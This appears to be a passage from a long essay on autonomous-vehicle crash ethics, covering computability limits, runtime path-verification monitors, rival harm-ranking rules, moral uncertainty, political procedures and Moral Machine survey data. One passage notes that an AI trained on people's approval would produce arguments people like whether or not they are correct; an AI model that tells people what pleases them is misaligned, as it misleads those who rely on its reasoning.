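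van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest two ways out, which are to restrict the programs that robots may run or to avoid non-trivial rules. As an example of the second, they mention a rule that always gives preference to the passengers' survival. That seems wrong by their own definition. A precise rule makes violations easier to recognise, but somebody can still program a car to violate it, so the rule is non-trivial. Restricting the programs is more promising.

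### Problems that outgrow the computer

Even a decidable problem may take too long to solve. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how the number of computing steps needed to solve moral problems grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n², and intractable if the number doubles with each added item.

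In one of Stenseke's examples, an agent can perform any of n actions, each at most once, and wants the combination with the best outcome. An imaginary oracle supplies the moral value of any combination, so the agent doesn't have to predict anything or choose a value standard. But two actions together may have an effect that neither has alone, so the agent has to check all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Four actions require 15 checks, or 64 if the order matters. Thirty actions require more than a billion checks even if the order doesn't matter. For 60 actions, a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 37 years.

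Prediction is similarly hard to compute. Stenseke describes a "Bayesian Trolley Problem", a network of eight yes-or-no variables that include whether it is raining or a public holiday, the number of train operators on duty and their stress, a runaway trolley, and the people in its path. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is intractable in general, and so is approximating them. Solving the partially observable decision processes that Roff used to describe driving is intractable over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number. Stenseke finds comparable obstacles in following general rules and in learning virtue from experience, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

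These results concern perfect solutions, meaning exact or guaranteed ones, to problems of unlimited size. Stenseke acknowledges that intractability is not a great worry when the input stays small. Eight yes-or-no variables, for example, have only 256 combinations, which any computer can go through immediately.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel show in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that the principles from the trolley debate differ in how much computing they need. They coded the switch and footbridge cases as planning tasks, gave each death and survival a number, and worked out which plans each principle permits. They also determined how hard it is to check a plan of any length.

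| Principle | Turn the trolley | Push the man | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing that is bad in itself (deontology) | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Cause no harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Reach the best possible outcome (utilitarianism) | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
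| Neither cause avoidable harm nor let it happen (after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics) | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

A problem that can be solved in polynomial time is tractable. Nobody knows a tractable method for co-NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. The deontological check is quick because it looks at each action once. To apply the rule against causing harm, the program has to check whether leaving out any subset of the actions would have avoided the harm, and a plan with k actions has 2ᵏ subsets. A utilitarian check compares the result with every state that another plan could have reached.

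Both trolley cases are small enough for the program to work out which actions each principle permits. Asimov's law is useless there because it forbids both acting and doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues had to enter by hand that pushing a man is bad in itself and that pulling a lever is not, so the program applied this distinction without deriving it.

### A drone that cannot make up its mind

Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that the halting problem limits moral reasoning itself. Passamonti recasts moral problems as questions for an algorithm and reasons that a machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search forever. In Passamonti's main example, a military drone may fail to decide between its options, while a human operator would always decide.

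The halting theorem does not support this conclusion. It shows that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but engineers can prove that a particular program stops, or make it stop by setting a time limit. If the drone has not decided by then, it carries out a default action, such as holding its fire. The comparison with the operator also uses two different tests. A drone with a time limit passes if the test is only to reach a decision, and Passamonti has not shown that a human would pass if the test is to reach the right decision every time.

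No single dilemma case can be undecidable in the technical sense. If the right answer to a case is either "brake" or "swerve", a program that always outputs that answer decides the case correctly. A problem can be undecidable only if one algorithm must handle infinitely many cases. The designer's difficulty in a single case is knowing which program is right, which is unrelated to the halting theorem.

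### Choosing a path in time

A motion planner compares a finite number of paths over a few seconds, so its calculation always ends and the halting problem does not arise. If it considers 1,000 paths and 10 predictions of how the traffic will move, with five people at risk in each combination, it makes 50,000 estimates of harm. If each estimate took 1,000 operations, a computer performing a billion operations a second, which is slow by current standards, would finish in a twentieth of a second.

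Intractability can still affect the decision because the number of possibilities grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. A car that could choose among five manoeuvres every half-second would have about 390,000 possible sequences over four seconds and about 95 trillion over ten. Every other road user who might react multiplies these numbers. A planner cannot examine every possibility, so it has to look only a short way ahead and sample the options, and it may miss the best path.

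Approximation is acceptable in most engineering, but in a moral dilemma it means accepting a morally worse solution. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50, and points out that someone must then justify how large a shortfall is acceptable. A car's designer has to weigh a better answer against a faster one, since the car keeps moving while the planner calculates. Unlike the halting problem, this trade-off limits the driving decision itself.

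### Checking the software

Undecidability matters more when a regulator wants to know, before a car goes on sale, whether its software could ever break a rule. By Rice's theorem, no tool can determine this for every program a manufacturer might submit. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of program-verification systems "can never be total". This is true of a tool that must judge every program, but it would be false if it meant that no individual program can have a complete guarantee.

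Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* on this distinction. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but argue that developers can instead start with components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The most common neural networks also perform a fixed number of operations on each input, so they always stop. A checker could in theory run such a network on every possible input, which makes the problem decidable, but there are far too many inputs to check in practice. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 8 bits per pixel has 2^8,000,000 possible versions, a number about 2.4 million digits long.

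Even if a network always stops, a system that runs it in a loop may not. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. An AV's software runs in a continuous loop, but its makers can put a time limit on each cycle.

A common objection to all halting arguments is that real computers have finite memory. A machine with finitely many states must eventually stop or repeat a state, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues answer that checking one computer would take a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. They are right about the size of computer needed, but engineers can avoid the regress by keeping the checker simple and proving it correct by other means. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in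 Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes traffic-rule checkers that Rizaldi and colleagues proved correct in this way.

Many engineers check individual paths rather than try to verify the whole planner. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) considers driving software too large and complex for formal approval, and proposes a supervisor that checks each path during the drive. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the planner supplies a fail-safe path along with the one it intends to follow. A verifier calculates everywhere other road users might be in the worst case, and approves the plan only if the fail-safe path avoids those places. This can take too long in busy traffic, so in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff have the car calculate a quick, cautious answer first and refine it if time remains.

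The theorem about the robot that does the opposite does not rule out these monitors. The module in that theorem has to predict what a program will choose, whereas a monitor checks a path the planner has already chosen and can block it. Even if a planner used the monitor to find a forbidden path and then proposed that path, the monitor would reject it.

Monitors give a strong guarantee, but only under certain conditions. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* offers "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Many dilemma cases begin when somebody breaks those rules, and a monitor that allows only collision-free paths may then reject every option. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that replaces any forbidden output with a harmless default, but it too requires at least one acceptable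 output for every input. In a dilemma case, no output satisfies a rule against endangering anyone. The monitor would need a rule for ranking harms, and enforcing that rule would not show that the ranking was right.

### The same limits on human drivers

Englert and colleagues point out that people, like robots, cannot solve their first three cases. A driver may not know whether a pedestrian is about to step back or whether a child is behind a van. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a person could always judge the switch software correctly, but there is little reason to think so. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that this search would never stop.

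Intractability applies to people too, since no driver can compare a billion combinations of actions in the second before a crash. Stenseke suggests that these limits may restrict what a moral theory can reasonably expect of anyone. Verification is also limited for people, because an examiner cannot inspect how a learner makes decisions and licenses them after a short test that proves nothing about how they would behave in a dilemma. It is still reasonable to demand more evidence from a carmaker, because the same fault may be present in thousands of cars.

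The lesser-evil case is different because neither a faster computer nor more information would settle it. The driver and the designer both need a standard for comparing the children's deaths with the workmen's injuries, and people don't agree on one.

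## Stating the value standard that the calculation needs

An invented case shows how much the AV's decision depends on the value standard. An AV comes round a bend and finds four pedestrians in its lane, too close for it to stop. If it brakes in a straight line, each of them has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves right, it will miss them, but a person on the pavement will have a 50 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves left into a barrier, only its passenger will be in danger, with a 60 per cent chance of dying. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody can suffer a non-fatal injury, and the forecasts are as accurate as possible.

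| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | four pedestrians, 25% each | 1.0 | 25% |
| Swerve onto the pavement | one person walking there, 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Swerve into the barrier | the passenger, 60% | 0.6 | 60% |

Three motion planners can use the same forecast, calculate correctly and still choose different actions. A planner that minimises expected deaths takes the car onto the pavement. One that follows the maximin rule, which picks the option in which the worst-off person fares best, brakes because nobody then faces a risk above 25 per cent. A third might rule out options that endanger uninvolved people and minimise expected deaths among the rest. It hits the barrier, which carries 0.6 expected deaths against 1.0 for braking.

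An expected number of deaths also doesn't show how likely each possible death toll is. If the four pedestrians' fates are independent, braking carries a 68 per cent chance that at least one of them dies (1 − 0.75⁴). If they are so close together that they all live or all die, there is only a 25 per cent chance that anyone dies, but all four would die together. The expected number is 1.0 in both cases. A designer who wanted above all to avoid any death would have the car mount the pavement in the first case and brake in the second.

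### Minimising expected deaths

The plainest argument for this rule is that every life counts equally, so it is better to lose fewer. Another appeals to self-interest. If the six people in the case had to choose a rule before learning which of them they would be, each would have an equal chance of being any of the six, so each person's risk of dying would be a sixth of the expected deaths. That risk is about 17 per cent if the car brakes, 10 per cent if it hits the barrier and 8 per cent if it goes onto the pavement. Anyone who only wants to live will choose the pavement. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to argue that a society should aim for the highest average well-being.

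This argument leaves out that a rule can improve everyone's chances beforehand and still wrong the people who lose. The philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery" is an example. In this thought experiment, a computer picks healthy people at random for doctors to kill, and each person's organs save at least two patients. The scheme raises everyone's chance of survival, so people who did not know their future health would have the same selfish reason to accept it, but few people think doctors may run such a scheme.

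Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, objects to adding up harms of very different sizes. Suppose a driver must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars. Kauppinen thinks the driver should set off the slide, and therefore counts a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the competing ones. This rule makes no difference in the case of the three manoeuvres, where every harm is a death. But a real cost function that covers injuries and property damage needs such a cut-off, and crash statistics do not show where to set it.

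### Protecting the worst-off person

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, also asks what self-interested people would choose if they did not know their own position, but arrives at the maximin rule. The idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" and thought they would guard against the worst position they might end up in.

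Leben's algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and if all the chances are equal, it chooses at random. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which four pedestrians each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving if the car slows down, and the passenger has a 1 per cent chance if it swerves into a wall. The car slows down and hits the four, which means about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about one. If the two percentages were swapped, it would swerve.

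Under the maximin rule, the number of people at risk matters only in breaking ties. If braking exposed forty pedestrians in the lane to a 25 per cent risk of death each, ten deaths would be expected, but the rule would still require braking rather than exposing one person to a 26 per cent risk. Leben replies that this result seems less strange to someone who does not know which person they will be, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The point about consistency is true, but it defends the rival rules just as well.

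Theorists disagree about whether people behind the veil would choose maximin. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak defends a view between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, on which everyone's well-being counts but the well-being of the worse-off counts more. A simple version here would rank the six people from most to least endangered and give each a smaller weight than the one before. With weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the pavement is still the best option, with a weighted risk of 3.0 against 3.6 for the barrier and 4.5 for braking. If each weight is half the one before, starting from 1, braking is narrowly best, at 0.47 against 0.50 for the pavement. The best option therefore depends on how steeply the weights should fall, which the forecast cannot determine.

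A more practical objection is that the maximin rule rewards people for being fragile. If better airbags cut the passenger's risk at the barrier from 60 to 20 per cent, the car would hit the barrier instead of braking. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, this would hardly discourage anyone from protecting themselves, because dilemma cases are rare and protection helps in every other crash. Minimising expected deaths has the same drawback, since it sends the car into the barrier once the passenger's risk falls below 50 per cent.

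### Sparing uninvolved people

Foot ranked the duty not to injure people above the duty to rescue them, which gives one reason to protect uninvolved people. The person on the pavement is safe until the car turns, so steering there would injure one person to rescue others. But Foot did not object to the tram driver steering towards the one man, and an AV's software is in a similar position to the driver.

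Thomson's early work on the trolley problem provides a better basis. In one of her cases, a mayor has to decide whether to turn a trolley away from five workmen on the main track and towards one person on a side track. The workmen have been warned of the danger and receive extra pay for it, while the person on the side track is having a picnic there because the mayor promised that it was safe. Thomson thought that the picnicker had the stronger claim against the mayor, and that the mayor should not turn the trolley. Someone on a pavement can likewise expect to be safe from cars, has not chosen to enter the road, and may gain nothing from AVs.

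These two arguments lead to different manoeuvres. If "uninvolved" means unhurt when the car brakes in its lane, the passenger is uninvolved too, so the rule forbids both swerves and the car must brake. Under the rule, the car swerves into the barrier only if the passenger counts as involved, for example because they chose to travel by car and benefit from it. A designer who writes "spare uninvolved people" into a specification therefore also needs to define "uninvolved" to settle what the car should do.

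The rule also needs a threshold. Taken strictly, it would forbid a swerve that exposed someone on the pavement to a 1 per cent risk, even if the swerve saved four people from almost certain death. Ordinary driving imposes tiny risks on people beside the road, so hardly anyone can think all such risks are forbidden. A fixed constraint does have a practical advantage, because other people can predict what the car will do. Pedestrians and drivers can easily learn that AVs never mount the pavement, but they could not follow a calculation whose result changes with every estimate.

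### Responsibility for the danger

The table does not show why the four pedestrians were in the road. Kauppinen thinks this can matter more than the number of people at risk. In one of Kauppinen's cases, three young men racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where another man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards him, even to save three lives, because the young men's recklessness created the danger.

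In a companion case, the three are marathon runners who followed a misleading sign onto an open road. They had no way of knowing this, so they keep their full right not to be harmed, and the driver should steer towards the one man. On this account, a person becomes liable to bear a risk by voluntarily doing something that they could have known might endanger someone and could reasonably have avoided. Liability means only that, if somebody has to bear the risk, it is fairer for it to fall on the person who created it, not that this person deserves to be harmed.

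Kauppinen extends this to the AV's user. Someone who chooses to travel by car knows that cars sometimes endanger others, and so is slightly liable even if the car is in perfect order, whereas a person sunbathing in a park is not. A human driver might be allowed to put their own life first, but a programmer is a third party and does not have that permission. The car should therefore brake if the four pedestrians ran out recklessly and hit the barrier if they are blameless, even though the probabilities are the same in both cases.

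Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose AV crashes did nothing different from any other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability. That reply is reasonable for an adult who took the car for convenience, but it does not cover a child in the back seat who did not choose the trip. Kauppinen also doubts that AVs will soon be able to tell recklessness from an honest mistake. One possible compromise is for people to take over the driving where such judgements matter, and another is to accept some unjust harm so that fewer people die.

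Because the user's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could draw lots, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking the user's life and a one-in-five chance of risking the bystander's. In the present case, that would give the passenger a 48 per cent risk of death and the person on the pavement a 10 per cent risk. Some philosophers hold that fairness can require a coin toss or a lottery instead of a count of lives. Katharina Rasmussen extended the debate over this view to probabilities in a 2012 paper cited in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

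A lottery over all three manoeuvres could give each of the six people the same 13 per cent risk of dying. The car would brake with a probability of 52 per cent, take the pavement with 26 per cent and hit the barrier with 22 per cent. Each pedestrian's risk would be about half what it is under the maximin rule, but there would be 0.78 expected deaths instead of 0.5. Whether the lottery is fair depends on whether fairness concerns people's risks before the draw or after it, when the car is heading for one of them.

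### The gap between facts and norms

Each of these rules adds a value standard to the forecast. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in 1739 that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The forecast "braking gives each pedestrian a 25 per cent chance of dying" does not establish whether the car should brake. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "the car should minimise expected deaths", and the need for it has nothing to do with undecidability.

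Engineers can still remove some dilemmas without resolving any moral dispute. In the car with better airbags, where the passenger's risk at the barrier is 20 per cent, all three rules lead to the barrier. A planner can also discard any manoeuvre that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody, which requires a premise that hardly anyone rejects. This rules out none of the original three manoeuvres, because each is the best option for someone.

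Pencolé (2021), in *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, warns against confusing a statistical norm, such as the average answer in a survey, with a moral one. Few moral principles translate directly into a mathematical function, Pencolé adds, so engineers have to make subjective choices, such as where to set the threshold for endangering uninvolved people. Pencolé also says that a calculation that weighs risks is no longer a moral evaluation, but deciding how to weigh them involves moral choices.

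### Dilemmas as benchmarks

AI developers usually measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. An image recognition benchmark, for example, might be a collection of labelled photographs, scored by the percentage that a program labels correctly. Some researchers have proposed testing the ethics of machines in the same way, with moral dilemmas as the test cases.

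LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls using moral dilemmas as benchmarks a category mistake, because the dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers use them to draw out intuitions, then vary the details to find out which feature makes the intuitions change. Their findings are conditional. If people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, some proposed distinction explains why. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, so a benchmark can test whether a program gets it right. To put the case of the three manoeuvres into a benchmark, somebody would first have to choose a value standard in order to mark "brake", "pavement" or "barrier" as the correct answer.

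Researchers could enter the most popular answer instead, but the score would then measure agreement with public opinion. LaCroix considers the reply that, because there are no moral facts, social acceptance is the closest measurable thing to ethics. LaCroix accepts that opinion data would be the right tool for measuring social acceptance, but objects to researchers who present the result as a measure of how ethical the machine is.

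In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) identify the assumptions behind ethics benchmarks. One is moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks, and another is that researchers can know which claims are true. Many philosophers reject realism. Some think that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if realism were true, because no set of test cases can cover the endless variety of rare situations.

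The argument from rare situations would also count against tests of whether a car can detect pedestrians, which are incomplete but still useful. "No right answer by design" is also too strong, since a case can be hard and still have a right answer. Foot expected her readers to agree about the tram driver and about the judge, and the puzzle was to explain why. Keeling's case of the skidding motorcyclist counts against harm minimisation only if it has a right answer.

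A designer needs only a weaker version of LaCroix's conclusion. As long as people disagree about the right answer to a dilemma, a high score on a test built from dilemmas can show that the software follows a stated rule, but not that it decides correctly. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate a machine if someone had first established utilitarianism as the correct theory. Likewise, a regulator that has forbidden AVs to mount an occupied pavement can fail any car that does so in a simulation, but it needs other grounds to justify the rule.

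### Looking for the correct theory

One of the rules above may be correct even though people disagree about them, just as one side was right when geologists disagreed about whether continents move. The designer's problem would then be not knowing which rule is correct, and research might solve it. But researchers would need some way to recognise the correct rule.

Leben's *Ethics for Robots* proposes a standard based on cooperation. It treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and argues that engineers should judge an algorithm by how well it solves that problem instead of copying human moral psychology. This turns part of ethics into a question that researchers can study with mathematical models, but only for people who already accept that the purpose of morality is cooperation and agree on which beings count as the cooperating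 parties. Someone who believes that people have rights whether or not they can cooperate will reject the test.

Anyone who relies on a more capable AI for the answer would still have to supply moral premises for it to reason from, or a standard for judging its conclusions. Such an AI might find an answer that people have missed. It could trace the consequences of each rule through millions of cases, expose contradictions, and produce new arguments, one of which might persuade nearly everybody. Hume's observation does not rule that out. But a persuasive argument can be mistaken, and people would need a way to tell whether this one was. A computer can check a mathematical proof because mathematicians agree on the axioms and the rules of inference. Checking for contradictions would not be enough here, because someone can apply any of the three rules consistently. If developers trained the AI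 on people's approval, it would learn to produce arguments that people like, whether or not they are correct.

Even finding the correct moral theory would leave a practical problem. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, imagine that they have found it and explained it to legislators. Other experts would very likely give conflicting advice. The legislators would still need a way to handle that conflict, and the correct theory would not provide one that all the experts accepted.

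### Acting under moral uncertainty

A designer who doubts that anyone will soon find the correct moral theory might try to act well without it. LaCroix cites a 2017 chapter by Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim on moral uncertainty and AVs. The idea is to give each moral theory a probability of being right and choose an action by taking all of them into account.

Suppose a designer gives a probability of 40 per cent to the rule of minimising expected deaths, 30 per cent to the maximin rule and 30 per cent to the rule of sparing uninvolved people, with the passenger counting as involved. The simplest way to choose is to follow the most probable rule, which sends the car onto the pavement. But the other two rules both rank the pavement below braking, and the designer thinks it 60 per cent likely that one of them is right.

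A more sophisticated method scores how bad each manoeuvre is under each theory, multiplies the scores by the probabilities and adds the results. In the table below, lower scores are better, and the score for endangering an uninvolved person includes a penalty equal to one death.

| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths (40%) | Maximin (30%) | Sparing uninvolved people (30%) | Weighted total | Total with maximin scores × 4 |
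|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The barrier has the lowest total, but braking would have the lowest if the designer multiplied all the maximin scores by four. The maximin rule would still rank the manoeuvres in the same order, so it gives no reason to prefer either scale. The designer has to decide how bad violating one theory is compared with violating another. Setting the penalty for endangering uninvolved people at one death is a similar choice. If the designer treats the ban on endangering them as absolute, the penalty becomes infinite, and even a tiny probability that the ban is correct will outweigh everything else.

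The designer could avoid comparing scores by holding a vote on each pair of manoeuvres, with each theory's ranking weighted by the theory's probability. The pavement then beats the barrier by 70 to 30, the barrier beats braking by 70 to 30, and braking beats the pavement by 60 to 40. Each manoeuvre loses to one of the others, so none wins overall.

Such methods are still useful because they require a designer to state doubts openly and may reveal an option that is tolerable on every theory. But they do not remove the need to choose a standard. The designer must assign probabilities to the theories, usually put the theories on a common scale, and decide which method to use, and philosophers disagree about how to do all three.

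### A decision for politics

Himmelreich calls for a political compromise because this disagreement persists. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's philosophy. It argues that people will probably never reach an ethical consensus on trolley cases, and that a consensus would be largely irrelevant anyway because the law determines who is liable for what a car does. If the law forbids killing the one and also forbids killing the five, nobody can obey it, and the state cannot justly enforce either duty. Legislators therefore have to make the law consistent. This is a good reason for a public decision, but it does not settle what the decision should be.

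Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues separate politics from morality more sharply than Himmelreich does. They think a legislator should ask what the community ought to do given its ends and the means available, and should treat citizens' moral opinions as facts to take into account. A parliament might, for example, prioritise pedestrians because they are the most vulnerable road users. Such a law would send the car into the barrier in the case of the three manoeuvres. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think it would not favour one group over another, because everyone walks on some days and travels by car on others. That is only roughly true, since some people walk far more than others.

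They accept that a community might rank individual freedom well above safety, and that a legislator's job would then be to serve that ranking. Keeling's objection that a majority can choose something immoral applies fully here. They reply that anyone may still criticise a law on moral grounds, but this does little to protect a minority that the community's ends leave out.

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a middle way between Himmelreich and Keeling. They start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that citizens of a free society hold incompatible moral views, many of them reasonable. A law that exposes people to serious risk must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, so it cannot rest on utilitarianism or any other single doctrine. Brändle and Schmidt propose beginning with moral commitments that citizens already share, such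 as the rights to life and bodily integrity, and adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

This would give a legislature good reason to reject a cost function that valued rich people's lives above poor people's. It may not settle which of the three manoeuvres to choose, because supporters of each rule can appeal to equality. Minimising expected deaths counts every life the same, the maximin rule protects whoever would otherwise bear the greatest risk, and sparing uninvolved people gives everyone the same protection from being drawn into someone else's accident. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that societies differ in how much their members agree on, and that the available solutions may differ as a result.

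A fair procedure can settle more disagreements than shared principles can, because people may accept a result they voted against. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest consensus conferences, in which citizens talk with experts and deliberate before policy is made. They would ask participants to consider the community's values and the public good instead of giving personal judgments about hypothetical crashes.

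Procedures also rest on value judgements, including ones about who takes part and which rights a majority may not override, but people agree on these more widely than on how a car should crash. A vote might still fail to produce a stable result. If a legislature divided 40, 30 and 30 per cent between the three rules, its votes on the three manoeuvres would form the same cycle as before, with each manoeuvre losing to another, and whoever set the order of voting could determine the outcome.

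Until a public body decides, the manufacturer makes the choice. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that people may be less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them, even if that is the most ethical action. A company therefore has a commercial reason to rule out the barrier before anyone compares 0.6 with 0.5 or 1.0.

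## Taking the standard from people's judgements

A designer without a settled moral theory could ask the public how the car should behave. Researchers have collected millions of answers and turned some of them into numbers that a motion planner could use. The designer still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask, how to combine the answers, and why the result should bind anyone.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

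*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of Americans, who were each paid 25 cents through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for the most moral programming was 85. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many lives it would save, and averaged only 23 per cent in the second survey when it would save a single pedestrian.

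Respondents were less keen to own a car that minimised casualties. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one to buy themselves. Most respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring these sacrifices. The median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

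Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people think everyone would be better off if all AVs minimised casualties, yet each person is tempted to ride in one that doesn't. They warn that a law imposing the casualty-minimising program could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the switch to safer cars. This warning depends on what people said they would buy in 2015, when no such car was on sale, and the researchers accepted that attitudes might change. It also applies less directly to robotaxis, because their passengers don't buy the car.

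A designer who used people's moral ratings as the standard would let the car endanger its passenger to save several pedestrians, but one who used their buying intentions would not. Both could truthfully claim to follow public opinion, and the surveys cannot determine which answer should count.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016 and showed visitors an AV that was about to crash. Two pictures showed which characters the car would kill if it stayed on course and if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

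Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The site also randomly varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 character types, including babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and dogs.

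Because several factors changed at once, Awad and colleagues calculated how much each one altered a character's probability of being spared, averaged over all the others. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young, which corresponds to sparing the young about three times out of four in a straight choice between a young group and an elderly one. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. There were weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

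Answers differed between regions. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, a statistical grouping produced three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. A car with regional weights would therefore change its priorities when it crossed from Germany into France, which belong to different clusters, while one with global weights would follow an average that few countries share exactly.

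Some of these differences correlated with social conditions. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know why. Whatever the cause, a designer who took weights from such a country would build a bias against poor people into the car, and a more accurate survey would reproduce that bias more closely.

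The respondents were also self-selected. About 586,000 of them gave demographic information, and only 27 per cent of those were women. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the national population, every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This suggests that imbalances in age, gender, income and education had little effect on the American results. Neither this reweighting nor a larger sample can correct for other differences between people who play a game about car crashes and people who don't.

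### From millions of answers to one formula

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data to build a system that makes ethical decisions. They reasoned that if nobody can specify the correct ethical principles, a machine can make the choice society would make. Their method has four steps.

*Collecting comparisons.* The team took 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 visitors, whom they treat as voters.

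*Learning each voter's preferences.* The system describes an outcome by 23 features, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they are passengers. It gives each voter a weight for every feature, multiplies features by weights and adds up the results to get a score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise. The probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

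Φ(β · x − β · z)

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability, using the normal distribution. Suppose Ann's weights are −0.6 for each person killed and a further −0.3 if the person is a child. Killing two adults scores −1.2 and killing one child scores −0.9, so the model gives Ann a 62 per cent chance of sparing the two adults.

A car cannot consult more than a million models in a split second, so the team summarised them beforehand by averaging all the voters' weights. If Ann's weights are −0.6 for each person and a further −0.3 for a child, and Ben's are −0.4 and −0.8, the averages are −0.5 and −0.55.

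*Voting.* In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. Killing the two adults now scores −1.0 and killing the child −1.05, so the car spares the child.

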